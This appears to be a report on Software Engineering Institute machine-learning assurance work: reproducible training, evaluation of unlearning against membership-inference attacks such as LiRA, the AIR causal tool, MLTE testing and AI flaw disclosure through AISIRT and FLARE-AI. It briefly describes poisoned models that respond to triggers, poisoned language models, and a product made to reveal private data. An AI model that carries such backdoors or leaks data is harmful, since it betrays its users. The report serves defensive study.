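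Identical results would help a buyer check a supplier's account of how a model was trained. Suppose the supplier delivers the model along with its training data, code, settings and seed. If training is fully deterministic, the buyer can repeat it on the same kind of machine and compare the parameters. Any difference means something in the supplier's account is wrong, perhaps because someone added training images or altered the finished model. Without determinism, the buyer would expect the parameters to differ anyway and could learn little from the comparison.

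For research on defenses, getting similar results matters more than getting identical ones. A finding that holds only for one seed on one type of processor does not meet the standard of independent reproduction in the SEI's *The Challenge of Adversarial Machine Learning*, even if the researchers who found it can repeat it exactly.

### Why a repeatable result can still be wrong

Repeating a run also repeats any mistakes in it. If the code applies the budget to rescaled images, it will report the same inflated robustness every time. Similarly, if the supplier's training data in the example above was already poisoned, the buyer's retraining would produce an identical model that responds to the same trigger. The matching parameters would confirm the supplier's account but would not show that the model is safe.

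Fixing the seed can also hide a problem. A team that always uses seed 3 from the table will find TRADES ahead by 2.1 points every time. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* argues more generally that deep learning researchers can use reproducible methods and still reach findings that others cannot reproduce. It warns that pursuing exactly repeatable numbers should not distract from the more important question of whether the conclusions hold when relevant conditions vary.

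Seeds are only one of those conditions. In a presentation of the Sandia work, Ahmed (2023) reported that seeds significantly affect model quality. Ahmed also described an experiment that kept the seed and the test data fixed but changed the training data and the ratio of training to test data. Every algorithm's performance still varied widely. So even running each method with 25 seeds would not show whether a defense works equally well with different training images.

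The team can sensibly use both kinds of reproducibility. It fixes the seed while debugging the code, so that any change in the result comes from a change the team made. It then varies the seeds, and if possible the training data, before drawing a conclusion about the defense.

### Availability and use

By its 2021 research review, the SEI had made Juneberry available to other researchers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. On March 22, 2022, Mellinger and Nick Winski, another contributor to "Train, but Verify", gave a tutorial on Juneberry at the Naval Applications of Machine Learning (NAML) workshop, according to the conference video site Underline (2022).

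These facts show that people outside the institute could obtain the framework and learn to use it, but not that they adopted it. The use the SEI documented in 2021 was in its own project. Published experiments that other groups ran with Juneberry, or code they contributed to it, would be better evidence of wider use.

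## Later research and tools: unlearning, AIR, MLTE and vulnerability reports

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

If a hospital trains a model on its patients' scans and later deletes one patient's files at their request, membership inference on the model might still reveal that the patient's scans were used to train it. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gone but Not Forgotten* that companies may have to remove a person's data from their trained models as well as from their databases.

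The sure way to do this is to train the model again without the scan, but that is expensive, and new requests keep arriving. Machine unlearning aims for nearly the same result at a much lower cost. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model M, the records to remove (the forget set, D_f) and the remaining training data (the retain set, D_r), and produces a new model:

M′ = U(M, D_r, D_f)

The new model should stay accurate and reveal as little as possible about the forget set, the records it is meant to forget. Exact unlearning requires proof that no influence of these records remains. Grimes and colleagues, who all worked at the SEI, studied approximate unlearning, which only has to remove the influence for practical purposes.

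They became interested in unlearning through a 2023 public competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. According to *gone but not forgotten* (2024), Grimes's account of the work, the legal department refused to let them enter. By then their preparation had convinced them that the field's tests needed improvement.

The most common test of unlearning records the model's loss on images it should have forgotten and on images it never trained on. A simple classifier then predicts from the loss alone which group each image belongs to. If it does no better than guessing, the unlearning appears to have worked.

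But an average can hide serious leaks. For example, an attacker given 1,000 forgotten images and 1,000 that the model never saw might identify ten of the forgotten images with certainty and guess on the other 1,990. The attacker's expected accuracy would be (10 + 995) / 2,000 = 50.25%, barely above chance, even though ten people would have lost their privacy completely. Grimes and colleagues therefore want researchers to report worst-case results, such as how many forgotten records an attacker can identify with very few false positives.

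The loss is also a poor clue by itself, because some images are harder than others. Suppose models typically have a loss of 4 on an unusual scan if they never trained on it, and 0.5 if they did. After unlearning, the hospital's model has a loss of 1.5. If that is ordinary for unseen images, the simple classifier will miss the leak, but an attacker who knows the typical losses for this scan will notice that 1.5 is suspiciously low.

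The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) uses this kind of comparison. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on random halves of the data to learn how a model's output for an image depends on whether it trained on that image. An earlier study adapted the attack to unlearning with 256 shadow models and 10,000 unlearning runs on each, or more than 2.5 million runs per algorithm. Grimes and colleagues adapted a version that takes less computation, needing only one unlearning run and no new shadow models for each image tested. It is weaker than full LiRA but much stronger than the usual test.

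Their second recommendation concerns attackers who have the model's outputs from before and after the deletion. If the hospital's old model was 99% confident about a scan and the new one is only 70% confident, while confidence in other scans has hardly changed, the hospital probably removed that scan. The deletion request has exposed the person who made it. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent this. Earlier research had found that comparing the old and new models' outputs often worked better than a standard attack, whether the new model was retrained or unlearned, though the effect was weaker for unlearned models. Approximate unlearning might therefore protect people better against this attack than a full retrain.

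The third recommendation is to test repeated unlearning, since real requests come one after another and small losses of accuracy can add up. Grimes and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data). In each of about 40 rounds, they removed another 1% of the original training images. They compared five unlearning methods with retraining, continuing to train on the retained images, and doing nothing.

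BadTeach, a method that makes the model imitate an incompetent "teacher" on the forgotten images, quickly reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, 10% with ten classes. Other methods maintained or even improved accuracy. A test with a single round of forgetting would not have revealed this difference. But accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has forgotten anything, so a method that does nothing would also pass this part of the evaluation.

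The paper gives no figures for its privacy results. Methods that resisted the simple attack did not necessarily resist stronger ones. Only some methods did better than retraining against an attacker who compared the two models, though the researchers had found none that leaked extra information. They tuned each method over 100 trials to keep validation accuracy high and bring a membership inference attack's accuracy close to 50%. That target is an average of the kind they criticize, but tuning against full LiRA would have been extremely slow. The paper makes a good case for better tests, but it is too preliminary to rank the methods on privacy.

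*Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting*, later work by another group, found a similar weakness in tests of methods that remove a whole class. A model trained without automobiles may label them as trucks, the most similar class it was trained on. If an unlearned model instead scatters automobiles across unrelated classes, it will pass a test that only checks whether it has stopped answering "automobile", but the odd pattern may still reveal which class the developer deleted. The researchers built a membership inference attack for whole classes and found that many existing methods only appear to make a model forget.

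### AIR: checking a classifier against cause and effect

The SEI's AI Robustness (AIR) tool addresses classifiers that have learned misleading patterns from their data. "Robustness" here means that predictions remain reliable when conditions change, not that the classifier resists attackers.

*Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) explains the tool with the example of a military unit that sends drones to photograph places of interest. The drones can start from one of two bases, Home or Away, and the unit wants to predict how the choice affects a mission's success. It has trained several classifiers and kept the best, but its results sometimes suggest that the base makes little difference.

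Invented numbers show how this can happen even when the base matters a lot. Suppose urgent missions are harder, and most of them start from Away:

| Missions | Home | Away | Away minus Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 8 of 20 succeed (40%) | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | +20 points |
| Routine | 56 of 80 succeed (70%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | +20 points |
| All | 64 of 100 succeed (64%) | 66 of 100 succeed (66%) | +2 points |

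Away raises the success rate by 20 points for both kinds of mission. The total hides nearly all of this, because Away gets most of the hard missions. The remedy is to compare the bases separately at each level of urgency, z, and weight the differences by how common each level is:

average causal effect = Σ P(z) × [P(success | Away, z) − P(success | Home, z)]

Half of these missions are urgent, so the effect is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, or 20 points. A classifier that predicts a difference of only 2 points would mislead a planner deciding where to launch.

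It is difficult to know which variables to adjust for. AIR's first step, causal discovery, uses the data to draw a graph of which variables influence which others. The user helps by ranking the variables in a file. The drone example has 19 variables on nine levels, with mission urgency at the top and images acquired at the bottom. For instance, the ranking allows temperature to affect ice on the aircraft, but not the reverse.

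In the next step, causal identification, AIR uses the graph to find two alternative sets of variables to adjust for. In the example, one set contained the sensitivity of the region and the other the urgency of the mission. The last step, causal estimation, calculates the effect of the base using each set and gives a confidence interval for each estimate.

The user compares the classifier's predicted effect with these intervals. If the prediction lies within both, AIR rates the model as working as intended. If it lies within only one, the model is probably fine, but some of the data should be checked. In the drone example, the prediction lay outside both, so Testa advised the planner to be wary of the classifier and to focus on region sensitivity and mission urgency when retraining it.

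One example can't establish how often these verdicts are right. Researchers could test this more directly on simulated data with a known causal effect, by counting how often AIR flagged good classifiers or missed bad ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust* claims that AIR shows whether patterns in data are cause and effect. That is true only if the graph is right and the data include the important common causes. If better crews fly from Away and nobody recorded their experience, AIR may attribute the effect of their skill to the base.

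AIR also usually works from the classifier's training data. If an attacker has poisoned that data, the causal estimate may be wrong too and could agree with the classifier. An average over many missions would not reveal a single adversarial example either.

By September 2025 the SEI was offering AIR, which might explain why a classifier's predictions are biased, to federal agencies as free open-source software and looking for Defense Department partners to try it. A later SEI tool, Portend, deals with the related problem of data drift, in which a working model's inputs gradually become different from its training data. According to *Artificial Intelligence Engineering*, an index of SEI blog posts, Portend simulates drift and identifies which measurements would detect it after deployment.

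### MLTE: agreeing on what to test

Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") is a process and a Python library for stating early what a system requires of a model and collecting evidence that the model meets those requirements. A highly accurate model can still be useless if, for example, it takes ten seconds to answer and the system has to react in one. The data scientists who built it may never have heard about the time limit.

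MLTE's developers came from the US Army's AI Integration Center, the Army Cyber Institute, the SEI and Carnegie Mellon's computer science faculty. In *MLTEing Models*, Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023) criticized experiment trackers such as MLflow for recording measurements without connecting them to the requirements of the whole system. This criticism largely applies to Juneberry too, since it doesn't determine how good a model has to be for a particular job.

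A later survey suggests that accuracy still gets the most attention. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports 128 answers from practitioners about which properties they test. Accuracy made up about 19% of the answers, while latency (the time a model takes to answer) and bias made up about 6% each. The question covered roughly what people do or should test, so actual testing may cover fewer properties than the answers suggest.

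In the 2023 version of MLTE, the developers and the people who will use the model first agree on a measure of accuracy and a minimum score. The developers train and test the model until it passes. Both sides then meet again to set requirements that depend on the wider system, such as those for computing resources or robustness, and the developers test the model against those too. The process ends with a report for everyone involved.

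Maffey and colleagues illustrated the later steps with a few lines of code:

1. The team writes a specification with two properties, how well the model does its task and how much computing power its training needs.
2. It collects evidence for both. An outside library calculates the model's accuracy, and MLTE measures how heavily the training job uses the processor.
3. It sets a condition, that accuracy must be greater than 0.85. MLTE compares the result with this condition and adds the outcome to the report.

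The example sets no limit on processor use, so the resulting report would show whether the model was accurate enough, but not whether processor use during training was acceptable. A real team would have to agree on a limit for that too, and much of the purpose of the meetings is to reach such agreements.

The SEI has since added a way to turn vague requirements into tests, which Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues described in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024). A quality attribute scenario describes a concrete situation and a measurable response. For an image classifier, "the model must be robust" might become "under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the model must label at least 45% of the test images correctly". The team can then write code that runs the attack and checks the score.

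MLTE's documentation for version 2.6.0 describes a "negotiation card" on which the team records its agreements, and a catalog of tests that other teams can reuse. If a model fails, the team reviews the card to see whether any requirement should change, then retrains. This makes sense when a requirement was unrealistic, but a team with a deadline could also lower the standard so that the model passes. Anyone who relies on the final report should check whether the requirements changed after the first tests.

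The evidence that MLTE improves models comes mostly from the people who developed it. In the 2023 paper, they acknowledged that they had not yet completed an empirical evaluation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024) stated that the Army center used MLTE in its own development process with "very positive feedback and results". Brower-Sinning and colleagues also reported fewer failures in production. These reports from real use are encouraging, but a comparison with similar teams that worked without MLTE would be more convincing.

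MLTE's main limit is that it tests only the requirements people have thought to write down. If nobody writes a requirement about leaking training data, a model can pass every test in the report and still fail a basic security policy. A badly chosen test causes a similar problem, since even the pixel-rounding defense could pass the PGD requirement above.

### Handling reports of flaws in AI systems

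Some flaws will get through even good testing, and outsiders will find them. For ordinary software, the usual response is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and then they publish the details. The SEI's CERT Coordination Center has long acted as an intermediary. It can assign a flaw an ID from a shared public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw.

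The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) examines what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs too. Some would fit easily, such as a programming error in a library that loads models. Adversarial examples are harder to catalog because almost every undefended image classifier is vulnerable to them. One entry for all classifiers would give users very little information, while a separate entry for each model would fill the catalog with duplicates of the same flaw.

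The SEI set up its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. The team's job is to analyze and respond to threats and incidents involving AI, and to lead research on how to do so, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the team's early lessons at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security event, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024).

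McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, has since argued that the main weakness is in how people report flaws. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she said that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, and that people who do report one often tell only a single vendor. Suppose ten companies build products on the same foundation model, and a user finds a way to make one product reveal private data. If the user tells only that company, it may add a filter to its own product and leave the other nine exposed. A coordinator can find out who else uses the model and bring in its original developer. The same applies to a deliberately poisoned model, a threat that SEI researchers have also studied in language models.

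McIlvenny helped write a paper that followed a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. Participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs at AI companies and better ways to share information. This work led to Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), an open-source website released in July 2026, which SEI staff helped develop with university and industry partners.

Anyone can use FLARE-AI's online form to describe a flaw in an AI model. The form turns the description into a standard report that other software can read, and the user chooses where to send it, for example to the model's developer, a government agency, a public database of incidents or the SEI. Reports to the SEI go into VINCE, the platform that the CERT Coordination Center already uses for software vulnerabilities. The center's experts and AISIRT review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange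 it with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE ID and publish a vulnerability note, a public description of the flaw.

The SEI's comments to NIST suggest one reason this review can be difficult. The thumbnails that the people-counting model saves are a vulnerability in the pharmacy but not at the guarded door. The model's developer could reasonably say that it works as designed, even though the company that installed it in the pharmacy has a serious problem. The coordinator therefore has to ask how each company uses the model, as well as what the model does.

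Repairs are often harder too. A software vendor can usually correct the faulty code and release a new version, but a model's developer may have to retrain it, and adversarial training can reduce accuracy without stopping every attack. Publishing the details on the usual schedule could help attackers before users have real protection, but keeping the details secret would leave users unaware of the risk.

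FLARE-AI can make reporting easier and get reports to the right people, but it can't supply the missing repairs. The university's announcement describes the reporting process but doesn't follow an actual flaw through it. Judging the system's value would take more than a count of reports. It would be more useful to know how many other affected products the reviewers found, how long the companies took to respond, and whether their repairs withstood a new attack.
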